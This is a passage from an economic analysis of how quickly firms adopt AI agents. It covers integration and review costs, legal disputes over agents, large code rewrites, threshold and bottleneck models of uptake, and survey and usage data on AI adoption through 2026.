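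The companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied had the same difficulty. All four companies at level 2 required a person to verify what agents produced, and one company in a safety-regulated industry required two people to review code. Two practitioners said that for some complex or unusual tasks, writing code from scratch was faster than checking and debugging the AI's code. Even so, one company reported that a group of agents reviewing code had cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

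In four of the twelve companies, experimental agents could do more than the company was willing to use in production. One company's agents analyzed possible malfunctions, rated their severity and wrote a table of safety requirements. The company could not use them for safety-related work because it would have had to document the limits of their behavior, and that behavior varied.

Better agents should make some of this checking unnecessary, since a firm could check a sample of claims instead of every one once errors became rare enough. But where regulation requires a human review, reliability alone won't remove it, and the people who do these reviews are a large part of oversight capacity.

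Letting agents use software through its screens does not reduce a firm's liability for their mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm can ask an AI vendor or an insurer to share the risk, but its lawyers then have to negotiate the terms, and an insurer will want evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes.

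### Amazon and the shopping agent

Much office work takes place on other organizations' websites, and those organizations may not want agents there. Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose built-in agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary browser and broke computer fraud laws. Perplexity says an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer.

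In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's agent from customers' password-protected accounts. The judge found strong evidence that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. A federal appeals court soon paused the order. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether a customer's permission is enough.

Amazon says it wants to protect customers' accounts and the quality of its service. It also has commercial reasons to object, since it earns money from advertisements that an agent has no reason to look at and offers its own shopping agents. Banks, insurers and suppliers could object to agents on their websites for similar reasons.

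If customers' permission is not enough, agent companies will have to make agreements with the websites their agents use. Screen use would then replace the technical task of building a connector with a legal one. But an agreement with a large platform could cover every user of an agent at once, so the legal obstacle could disappear much faster than the problem of scattered data, which each firm has to sort out for itself. A refusal by the platform would also affect every user of the agent.

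### Agents that rewrite old software

Agents can do some of the remaining integration work themselves. The best evidence is in software, where replacing an old program used to be so expensive that companies often put it off for years. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

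GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, in the newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026), the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support. The engineer put the AI bill, excluding salaries, at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that the project would once have taken a team one or two years.

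Other companies report similar savings with less detail. The payment company Stripe says Claude Fable 5 cut five months of engineering to days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. An engineer at the web company Vercel told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had finished projects in a few days that his team had spent weeks on with other models. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic chose that testimonial for its launch.

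Anthropic owns Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot, so both rewrites are also good advertising. But software engineers can inspect and run Bun, so that rewrite is more convincing than a testimonial. The two projects are strong evidence that agents can replace large programs quickly, but weaker evidence about integration work in general, because the engineers who led them knew the software and had the authority to change it.

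### Why a hospital or a bank is harder

Bun was a good candidate for an agent because its developers could already check whether the new version worked. Bun's large collection of automated tests is written in JavaScript and TypeScript rather than Zig, so engineers could run the same tests on the old program and the new one. When a test failed, Claude could change the code and try again without harming anyone outside the project.

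Without such tests, people would have had to check the code by reading it. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,070 hours to read 535,000 lines, or about six months of full-time work. The rewrite would still have taken less work than writing everything by hand, but it would have taken longer than 11 days.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that even in software, tests could detect many errors in code but could not establish that a program did what its designers intended. Most of the uses practitioners reported were close to coding, where tests and error logs give at least a partial check. Deciding what a program should do, or how its parts should fit together, depends on more widely scattered knowledge, and there are fewer automatic checks for those decisions.

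A bank has tests for its software too, but they cover only part of what has to work. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed as soon as customers began to use it. Many could not reach their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million. People ran that migration, but an agent would have had the same problem, since some faults appeared only under the load of millions of real customers. A bank also can't simply reverse a day's transactions after a failure, because some of the money will have moved to other banks.

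A hospital has even fewer automatic checks. Suppose an agent replaces the system in which doctors order drugs. It can test whether the new system stores each dose correctly, but it can't discover by testing that nurses on one ward have always read "as before" to mean the dose from the patient's last admission. The nurses may never have written this down, and the first sign of trouble could be a patient who gets the wrong dose. Correcting the code afterward wouldn't undo that. The hospital can run the old and new systems side by side for a few weeks, but then nurses have to enter everything twice.

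Some parts of a bank or hospital do resemble Bun. An agent could rewrite the program that calculates interest and compare its results with ten years of past statements. A billing department could test an agent on claims that insurers have already paid or refused. Agents will probably be deployed in these parts first, and organizations could add to them by recording more of their past decisions in a form that agents can check their work against. That recording is also integration work, and people would have to do it long before it brought any benefit.

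### Engineers inside the customer's offices

AI companies also send people to do integration work. OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company to place engineers inside customers' organizations, where they connect AI systems to the customer's data and redesign work around those systems. Business software vendors have long relied on partners for similar work, and setting up a large system can take a year or more.

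Palantir builds data systems for companies and governments. In 2016 and 2017, at least a third of its employees worked on installing the software, training users and persuading customers' staff to release data. It preferred companies in serious trouble, whose executives had a strong reason to cooperate. Its engineers made themselves useful to front-line workers, then relied on those workers and the executives to overcome resistance from middle managers. Much of this work was persuasion, which better software would not have replaced.

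Agents can still make these engineers far more productive. Suppose a team needs six months to prepare a department for agents, with four months spent on technical work and two on obtaining data and approvals. The team completes two departments a year. If agents cut the technical work by 90%, each department takes 2.4 months and the team completes five a year. Even if agents did all the technical work instantly, the team could complete only six.

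The number of engineers also limits how many customers a vendor can serve at once. A vendor with 500 teams, each completing five departments a year, would prepare 2,500 departments annually, far fewer than a large economy has. Engineers can help more customers if they turn what they learn into a product, such as a standard set of permissions and tests for insurance claims.

### Starting without old procedures

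A new firm can avoid much of this work. It can keep all its records in one place, choose software that agents use well and write down its rules from the start. It has no old system to replace and no managers whose departments would lose staff. The only level 3 company in *Agentic AI in Industry* had some of these advantages, since its work ran on a single cloud platform and it had little old software. It had got further with agents than the other companies, although people still had to judge whether the agents' output made sense. It is plausible that these advantages explain its progress, but one company is too few to show that they do.

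New firms speed up the spread of agents more in some industries than in others. A software or marketing company can open with a few people and some subscriptions. A new bank needs a license, capital and customers who trust it with their salaries, and a new hospital also needs a building and doctors. All of these firms still have to deal with suppliers, regulators and websites that set their own rules for agents.

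British banking gives some idea of how long this can take. Monzo, founded in 2015 without branches or decades-old computer systems, was one of Britain's most successful new banks. It reached about ten million customers in 2024, but many of them still kept their main account at an older bank.

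## What makes an uptake curve steep or shallow?

The speed of uptake across the economy depends largely on how spread out firms' switching dates are. That spread depends mainly on how much the firms differ and how fast costs fall. A simple model turns those two quantities into a 10–90% time. It also helps explain why a rapid fall in the price of AI might not bring rapid uptake.

### A threshold model

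Suppose each firm adopts agents as soon as their total yearly cost, including integration, is less than their work is worth to the firm. All firms face the same cost, but agents are worth more to firms that handle more transactions, pay higher wages or lose less when an agent makes a mistake. For simplicity, every firm has the same amount of suitable work and hands over all of it on adoption, so the share of firms that have adopted equals uptake. Paul David used a similar model in the 1960s to explain when American farms became large enough to justify a mechanical reaper.

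Agents may be worth ten or twenty times as much to one firm as to another, so it makes sense to work in logarithms. Assume that the logarithm of worth follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a spread, or standard deviation, of σ. Assume also that the logarithm of cost falls by g each year. A bell curve has 10% of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle and another 10% more than 1.28 above it. Cost therefore has to cross 2.56 standard deviations for uptake to go from 10% to 90%:

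10–90% time ≈ 2.56σ / g

With σ = 1.5, agents are worth about 47 times as much to a firm at the 90th percentile as to one at the 10th. After the first firm adopts, cost must fall about 47-fold before the second adopts, and the time this takes depends on how fast cost falls each year.

| Yearly fall in total cost | g | 10–90% time |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2.56 | 1.5 years |
| 72% | 1.28 | 3 years |
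| 32% | 0.38 | 10 years |
| 20% | 0.22 | 17 years |

At this spread, uptake is sudden if total cost falls by more than 72% a year and gradual if it falls by less than 32%. The 13-fold rate is an estimate of how fast AI is getting cheaper. The 20% rate is an assumption about integration work, which has no standard price index. It is consistent with history if the same assumed spread applies to past innovations, because the 15 to 30 years that most of them took would then correspond to costs falling by 12% to 23% a year.

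The spread matters as much as the rate. Halving σ would halve all the times in the table. Uptake could still be sudden with costs falling by 20% a year, but only if agents were worth less than twice as much to the firm at the 90th percentile as to the firm at the 10th.

Better agents can also raise the value of their work, which has the same effect in the model as lower costs. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) proposes a formula for a single task that multiplies the value of a success by its probability, then subtracts the expected cost of failure and the cost of the user's time and effort. The paper fits its adoption curves largely to synthetic data, so it is weak evidence about real firms, but its formula shows how a modest improvement in reliability can make a whole category of work worthwhile at once. Suppose a success is worth $10, a failure costs $50, and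 using and checking the agent costs $1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time loses $3 per task on average, while one that succeeds 90% of the time gains $3. The threshold model represents this change from loss to gain poorly because it assumes that agents are always worth something.

### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

The 13-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, another model reached that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the price of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

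The rate of price decline varied from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. It was 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new and 4.7-fold two years later. Even 4.7-fold a year would give a 10–90% time of about 2.5 years, so the conclusion that AI prices alone would allow sudden uptake doesn't depend on the exact rate.

This depends on whether the price of a benchmark score is the price that matters to a firm. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and other methods give very different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

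*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index, adjusted for model quality, from more than 21,000 posted prices. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%, which would give a 10–90% time of a little over five years. The price per completed task, however, stopped falling. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, used more tokens, and token use grew faster than the price per token fell. The estimated rate of decline in the index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the estimate.

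These findings conflict less than they appear to. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, while many customers switch to a better and more expensive model as soon as one appears. A firm that only needs its invoices matched correctly can keep the same standard, so once agents meet it, the firm's costs should fall at a rate closer to Epoch's. A firm whose work is still too hard for the best agents gains little from cheaper versions of older ones.

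### The slower cost soon governs

A firm pays for both the AI and the integration. Suppose the two costs start out equal, but the AI cost falls 13-fold a year while the integration cost falls 20% a year.

| Year | AI cost | Integration cost | Total | Fall in total since previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 3.8 | 40 | 43.8 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 32 | 32.3 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 21% |

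By the third year, the total cost is falling at almost the same rate as the integration cost. Even if AI became free, the firm's total cost would barely change. If uptake is 10% in year 0, it takes about 14 years to reach 90%, not much less than the 17 years it would take if integration were the only cost.

The steepness of the curve depends heavily on integration's starting share of total cost. If that share is 10% when uptake is 10%, uptake takes about seven years to reach 90%, compared with 1.6 years if the share is 1%. For uptake to be sudden, integration has to start at no more than about 4% of total cost. This is hard for a bank to achieve, though perhaps not for a programmer who can install an agent in an afternoon.

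The gradual forecast is therefore compatible with fast progress in AI, but it requires integration to be a substantial part of the cost and to get cheaper slowly. The second condition could fail if agents do integration work themselves, and both would fail with a drop-in agent.

### A tenfold cut all at once

Suppose uptake has reached 20% when a drop-in agent goes on sale and cuts total cost to a tenth. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the cut is worth 1.54 standard deviations when σ is 1.5. Uptake of 20% is 0.84 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. The cut moves that point to 0.69 above the middle, which raises uptake to about 76%.

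A price cut raises uptake steeply only if it greatly reduces the total cost of deployment. If integration makes up 90% of that cost and only the AI becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by 9% and uptake rises from 20% to just 22%. The starting level of uptake also matters, because few firms are close to the adoption threshold when uptake is very low. A tenfold cut in total cost would raise uptake from 1% to only 21%.

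The 10–90% time can hide such a jump. If costs fall by 20% a year before and after the tenfold cut, uptake takes about three years to go from 10% to 20%, jumps to 76%, and takes about four more years to reach 90%. The total is roughly seven years, which counts as neither gradual nor sudden, even though more than half of all firms switch at once. In practice the jump would be less abrupt, because firms need time to test an agent and get approval, whereas in the model they act immediately.

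### Why firms may wait

Firms in the threshold model adopt as soon as agents are worth more than they cost. But a sensible firm might wait longer if it expects better agents. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that expecting rapid improvement can slow a technology's adoption, because buyers don't want to be stuck with a version that will soon be obsolete.

Suppose integrating an agent costs $1 million, saves $400,000 a year and becomes worthless when a better agent arrives. The firm comes out ahead only if the better agent is more than 2.5 years away. If half of the work stays useful, perhaps because the new agent needs the same clean records, the firm has only $500,000 to recover before then, which takes 1.25 years. If 90% stays useful, it takes three months. A firm that can switch models without redoing much else therefore has little reason to wait, even if new models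 come out several times a year.

A firm might also wait for integration itself to get cheaper. If the agent's yearly benefit will last indefinitely, waiting a year is worthwhile when the cost of integration will fall by more than that benefit. Suppose integration costs $1 million now and the benefit is $400,000 a year. If the cost falls by 20% a year, waiting would cut it by $200,000 but lose $400,000 in benefits, so the firm should start now. If the cost halves every year, waiting would cut it by $500,000, so the firm should wait a year. It should not wait a second year, because the next halving would cut the cost by only $250,000.

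Uncertainty gives firms another reason to wait. Suppose the better agent is equally likely to arrive in one year or in five, and the firm will know which after a year. If it integrates now, it loses $600,000 in the first case and gains $1 million in the second, for an average gain of $200,000. If it waits, it neither gains nor loses in the first case. In the second, it integrates with four years left and gains $600,000, so the average gain is $300,000. Integrating now is profitable on average, but waiting yields $100,000 more, which economists call the option value of waiting.

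Firms can protect themselves without postponing everything. Martindale (2026) points out in *The price of AI is crashing* that subscriptions and loyalty to one vendor have limited appeal when prices fall so fast. A firm can instead sign a short contract and spend its integration budget on records and rules that any agent could use.

Waiting delays the start of uptake but can make the later rise steeper if many firms are waiting for the same advance. It also makes the early part of the curve hard to interpret, because low uptake could mean that firms see little value in agents or that they expect much better ones soon.

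### Bottlenecks

The steps that still depend on people limit how much agents can speed up a process. If agents instantly do the steps that used to take half the time, the other half remains, so the whole process is twice as fast. If they do the steps that took 90% of the time, it is at most 10 times as fast, and at 99%, at most 100 times. The limit is 1 / (1 − p), where p is the share of the original time spent on the steps that agents take over. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967.

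A loan application might need 90 hours of document checks and 10 hours of a credit officer's time. If an agent eliminated the first 50 hours of checks, the process would be twice as fast. Eliminating the other 40 as well would make it ten times as fast as it was originally, and then eliminating nine of the credit officer's ten hours would make it a hundred times as fast. Agents can therefore improve steadily for years while the process speeds up only a little, then make a large difference when they take over the remaining steps.

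The limit applies to a process whose steps and staff are fixed. A bank could move clerks from document checks to credit decisions, or stop requiring an officer's decision on small loans. It has less control over a waiting period set by law.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies a similar idea to the whole economy. Restrepo defines bottleneck work as work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, and that becomes ever more valuable if it doesn't. His possible examples include energy, logistics and scientific research. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at its current level without holding back growth. Restrepo proves that if AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. This happens because the reward for automating whatever remains keeps rising as everything else expands.

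The theorem describes where such an economy ends up, not how long it takes to get there. But it suggests that a bottleneck is a poor reason to expect uptake to level off permanently, because a firm gains more from removing a bottleneck as agents do more of the work around it.

### Work that fails if one step fails

Amdahl's law is about time, whereas Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* is about quality. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It multiplies the quality of a product's tasks instead of adding them, so one badly done task can ruin the product. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

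When qualities multiply, a firm can face the same all-or-nothing choice AT&T did with its switchboards. Suppose a product is worth $100,000 if two tasks are done perfectly, but workers do each at 50% quality, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $25,000. A machine that does one task perfectly costs $35,000. Buying one raises the product's value to $50,000, a gain of $25,000, which is less than the machine costs. Buying two raises it to $100,000, a gain of $75,000 for $70,000. As the price of a machine falls from $40,000 to $35,000, the firm therefore goes straight from buying none to buying two.

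Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *O-Ring Automation*, using a model of workers and machines. Firms may have to automate several tasks together, and they may do so abruptly even when machines improve smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb also study the focus mechanism, their term for how workers use the time that automation frees. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

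Automating one task can delay the automation of others, because the worker has more time to do the remaining tasks well. Suppose a worker divides six hours equally among three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Output is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others. Ignoring its cost, the machine is worth using if its quality is above about 0.89, less than half the worker's original quality, because 0.89 × 3 × 3 is about 8. The worker now does each remaining task at a quality of 3, so a second machine is worth using only if its quality is above 1.5. In this example, the firm automates one task at a time as machines improve. Whether a job changes in one step or several depends on what the machines cost and how much workers gain from having fewer tasks.

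The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a process in which AI can do several consecutive steps before a person checks the result. A longer chain is more likely to fail, and the worker then has to prompt the AI and check its output again. But the worker checks only the final output, so each additional step saves time if the AI is reliable enough.

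One of their examples has three steps.

| Step | Time for a person | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two. Using AI for step 2 would take an average of 3.5 / 0.30 = 11.7 units of human time, almost twice as much as doing it by hand. Only step 3 is worth giving to AI, at 4 / 0.90 = 4.4 units, which brings the total to 35.4. But if AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the final result, an attempt succeeds about 26% of the time and the average total is 4 / 0.2565 = 15.6. The firm should therefore give AI step 2, even though AI usually gets it wrong, because doing so avoids the slow first step.

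Demirer and colleagues use the term "reorganization thresholds" for the levels of AI quality at which the best arrangement of work changes. In their two-step example, quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 units of time. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does only the easier step, and the time falls slowly to 10.3. Above 0.92, AI does both steps, and the time falls to 4 as quality reaches 1, so the last 0.08 or so of improvement saves more time than the previous 0.42 or so.

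These results depend on the person recognizing a failed attempt, and on a long chain being no harder to check than its last step. That is plausible for a program with good tests, but less so for a set of accounts, where an early error can leave the final page looking normal.

Demirer and colleagues also compare the model with data on business processes, occupations and the use of Anthropic's AI. AI-executed steps occur next to one another more often than they would by chance. Similar steps are more likely to go to AI when AI also does the neighboring ones. Processes use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered, even when the share of such steps is the same. For occupations, the researchers had a language model order the tasks, but they found the same pattern in processes that practitioners had ordered. This is good evidence that neighboring steps affect whether a step goes to AI.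 It doesn't test whether firms reorganize abruptly as AI improves, which would require data on the same processes over time.

In the threshold model, abrupt reorganization within firms makes the national curve steep only if σ is small. Firms that use the same accounting software and follow the same tax rules may well have similar thresholds for invoices, but are less likely to have them for product design.

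### Imitation and competition

The threshold model leaves out how firms influence one another. Managers often adopt a technology because they have seen it work elsewhere. In imitation models, such as the one Frank Bass published in 1969, this can produce an S-curve even if all firms are identical and costs never fall. The shape of a curve alone therefore can't show whether firms were waiting for lower costs or for evidence from other firms.

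One way to model imitation is to let the worth of agents rise with uptake. If the logarithm of worth is k higher when everyone uses agents than when nobody does, the 10–90% time becomes (2.56σ − 0.8k) / g. The 0.8 is the rise in uptake between 10% and 90%. Imitation has to be very strong to make uptake look sudden when costs fall slowly. With costs falling 20% a year, the 10–90% time drops from 17 years to about 15 if universal use would double the worth of agents, and to about 9 if it would increase it tenfold.

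Competition can have a similar effect. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition can push firms to automate more than is good for them collectively. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $50,000 but reduces spending on the industry's products, which costs the industry's firms $80,000 in total. A firm that bears a tenth of that loss gains $42,000, so it replaces the worker, although the industry loses $30,000. If every firm reasons this way, they all end up worse off. This result is theoretical and depends on displaced workers not finding similar incomes soon.

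Competition doesn't always speed up adoption. If early adopters cut their prices, a firm that hasn't yet adopted agents may sell less and so have less to gain from them. It may also close, as the least productive French cotton mills did, and uptake then rises because there is one fewer firm without agents.

### Regulation and computing power

Regulation can flatten a curve, cap it or produce a jump. A rule that a human must review every decision sets a minimum cost for using agents. If that minimum is a tenth of the total cost at which uptake was 20%, uptake in the model can't rise above about 76%, however cheap the AI becomes. If a regulator later drops the rule, firms that were waiting can all adopt at once. Regulation that settles who is liable for an agent's mistakes could also speed up adoption by making costs easier to predict.

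Agents also need computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If each task keeps using the same amount of computing power, and office work keeps the same share of the total, the ninefold growth from 10% to 90% uptake would take about 1.4 years at the faster rate and 2.3 years at the slower one. Computing power would then allow sudden uptake, but a rise from 10% to 90% in a few months would require capacity that was already idle. The rise would take longer if better agents use more computing power per task, as Zhu's finding on reasoning models suggests they might.

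The number of agents also depends on which model they run on. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. Fewer could run if their work needed a more expensive model.

When capacity is short, its price rises and firms use it where it is worth most. In Restrepo's model, people can keep doing a job that AI could do, because the same computing power produces more elsewhere. A shortage would therefore slow uptake first in work where agents save little, such as tasks that people already do quickly and cheaply.

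## What does the uptake of agents up to late 2026 show?

By mid-2026, about a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, grew more than fivefold in the first five months of that year. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity or employment. These results are compatible because they measure different things. None of them measures uptake, which is the share of suitable work that agents do.

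### Five things to count

| Measure | What it captures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that report any use | Whether anyone in the firm used AI recently | One employee with a chatbot counts as much as a department run by agents |
| Workers who use AI | Individual habits, including use the employer doesn't know about | How much of each job the AI does |
| Hours or tasks affected | How much work involves AI | Whether the AI did the work or only gave advice |
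| Spending | What customers pay | Falling prices, which let the amount of work grow faster than the bill |
| Output | Whether firms produce more | Other causes of growth, and savings that firms pass on to customers |

Hours and tasks come closest to uptake, but official statistics cover them least. The best official figures count firms.

### A fifth of firms and two-fifths of workers

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports a Bureau of Economic Analysis figure of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* follows the Census survey to August 9, when use ranged from roughly a fifth of the smallest employers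 to more than a third of the largest.

Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services"; it now asks about AI used in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of the apparent jump at the end of 2025 therefore comes from the new question. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025, though from a low level.

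Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about that many were. Firms' reported plans up to May 2026 did not suggest a jump in use by the autumn. If adoption kept rising by about three percentage points every six months, it would take about 13 years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, though adoption rarely rises at a constant rate.

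Measured AI use is much higher among workers than among firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while 41% of workers said in November that they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap arises because firms that use AI are larger on average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers.

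That still leaves a gap of nine percentage points. If the two surveys covered the same workers, at least 9% of workers were using AI at firms that said they didn't use it, even if everyone at the adopting firms did. The surveys don't match exactly, since one covers only private employers and the other also includes government staff and the self-employed. But some unofficial use is likely, because an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

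The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimate that American workers spent 5.7% of their work hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. Those hours include time when workers asked a chatbot for advice but did the work themselves, so agents did a smaller share of the work.

### Effects on output

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, far more than in the Census survey, probably because the samples and questions differ. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Most saw no effect over the previous three years, but they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. That productivity gain is worth having, but it is far smaller than one would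 expect if executives foresaw sudden uptake across office work.

Company accounts show a similar pattern. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. He found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat across 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Flat margins are weak evidence that AI has had no effect, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is somewhat stronger evidence, but it too could hide a gain if firms cut their prices. Large companies also do a lot of work that AI hardly affects, so even a big improvement in one department might not show in company-wide figures.

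The evidence for a more famous figure is much weaker. In August 2025, newspapers reported that 95% of company AI pilots had produced no return. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The 95% comes from a chart about AI tools built for a specific task. About 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting benefit. The other 95% therefore includes 40% that had never looked into the tools and another 40% that had looked into them but not run a pilot. A quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The report gives a success rate of about 40% for general-purpose chatbots.

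Even the corrected figure is unreliable. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations interviewed, 5% is two or three of them. The researchers relied on what people told them about benefits rather than on company accounts, and they would have counted a project that paid off after two years as a failure. NANDA also develops technology for connecting agents, and the report recommends such technology as part of the solution. Most firms may well have gained little from AI by mid-2025, but the larger executive survey is much better evidence of that.

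### What people hand to Codex

The largest study of agents in use is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Its authors all worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, which gave them access to usage data that outsiders don't have. They used automated classifiers to sort requests, so no researcher read users' messages.

Codex began as a programming tool, and most of its use still involves software. But people also use it to draft documents, analyze data and coordinate with colleagues, and the number of non-developers using it has grown faster than the number of developers. The researchers compared people on personal plans with people whose employers pay, as of June 11, 2026.

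| | Personal accounts | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% |
| Codex's share of text output from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% |
| Codex users who used at least one saved set of instructions that week | 25.7% | 30.4% |

A small number of people account for most of the output. Codex produced 26.8% of the text that the average engineer with a company account got from OpenAI's tools, but 88.3% of the combined text that all such engineers got. The figures would be roughly the same if seven in ten engineers used only ChatGPT and the other three used only Codex, with each Codex user generating seventeen times as much text as each ChatGPT user. Total output can therefore grow quickly while most employees work as before.

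Users are also asking for longer tasks. The researchers had a classifier estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of sampled users who asked for at least one task of an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who asked for a task of more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The sample covered 0.1% of personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so it may not represent companies. The figures also count requests whether or not the agent completed them.

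Running several agents at once is less common. More than a tenth of users ran three or more at the same time at some point in a week, but about two-thirds never ran more than one. OpenAI's own staff, who have unlimited use and plenty of help, run several at once far more often.

The use of saved instructions, which Codex calls skills, bears more directly on integration work. A skill might contain a team's rules for a monthly report and any software the agent needs to produce it. The share of users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. Plugins, which package skills with connections to other software, drove much of this growth. So did custom skills that users or their companies wrote. A plugin lets a supplier do integration work once for many customers, as corn breeders did for farmers, but someone has to write a custom skill for each team that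 works differently.

The fivefold growth in users has more than one cause. OpenAI released desktop apps for Mac and Windows during the period and opened Codex to people on its free plan. Some of the new users had probably been willing to try an agent earlier but had no easy way to do so.

### How companies differ

In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) study ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that large organizations buy for their staff. They too were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Their data cover organizations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026. Almost all the use in that period was chat and only a little was Codex, so the study is better evidence about firms than about agents.

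The amount of text that the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Firms that had already adopted it by June 2025 increased their use almost fourfold. If June's total is 1, the total grew by 6, and these firms added about 3 of that. About half of the growth therefore came from existing customers, and a count of firms would have missed it.

The researchers matched some customers to American public companies. The median customer had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for non-customers. Within an industry, companies in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. But among adopters, larger companies used the product less per employee. This suggests that large companies find it easier to buy licenses than to get all their employees to use them.

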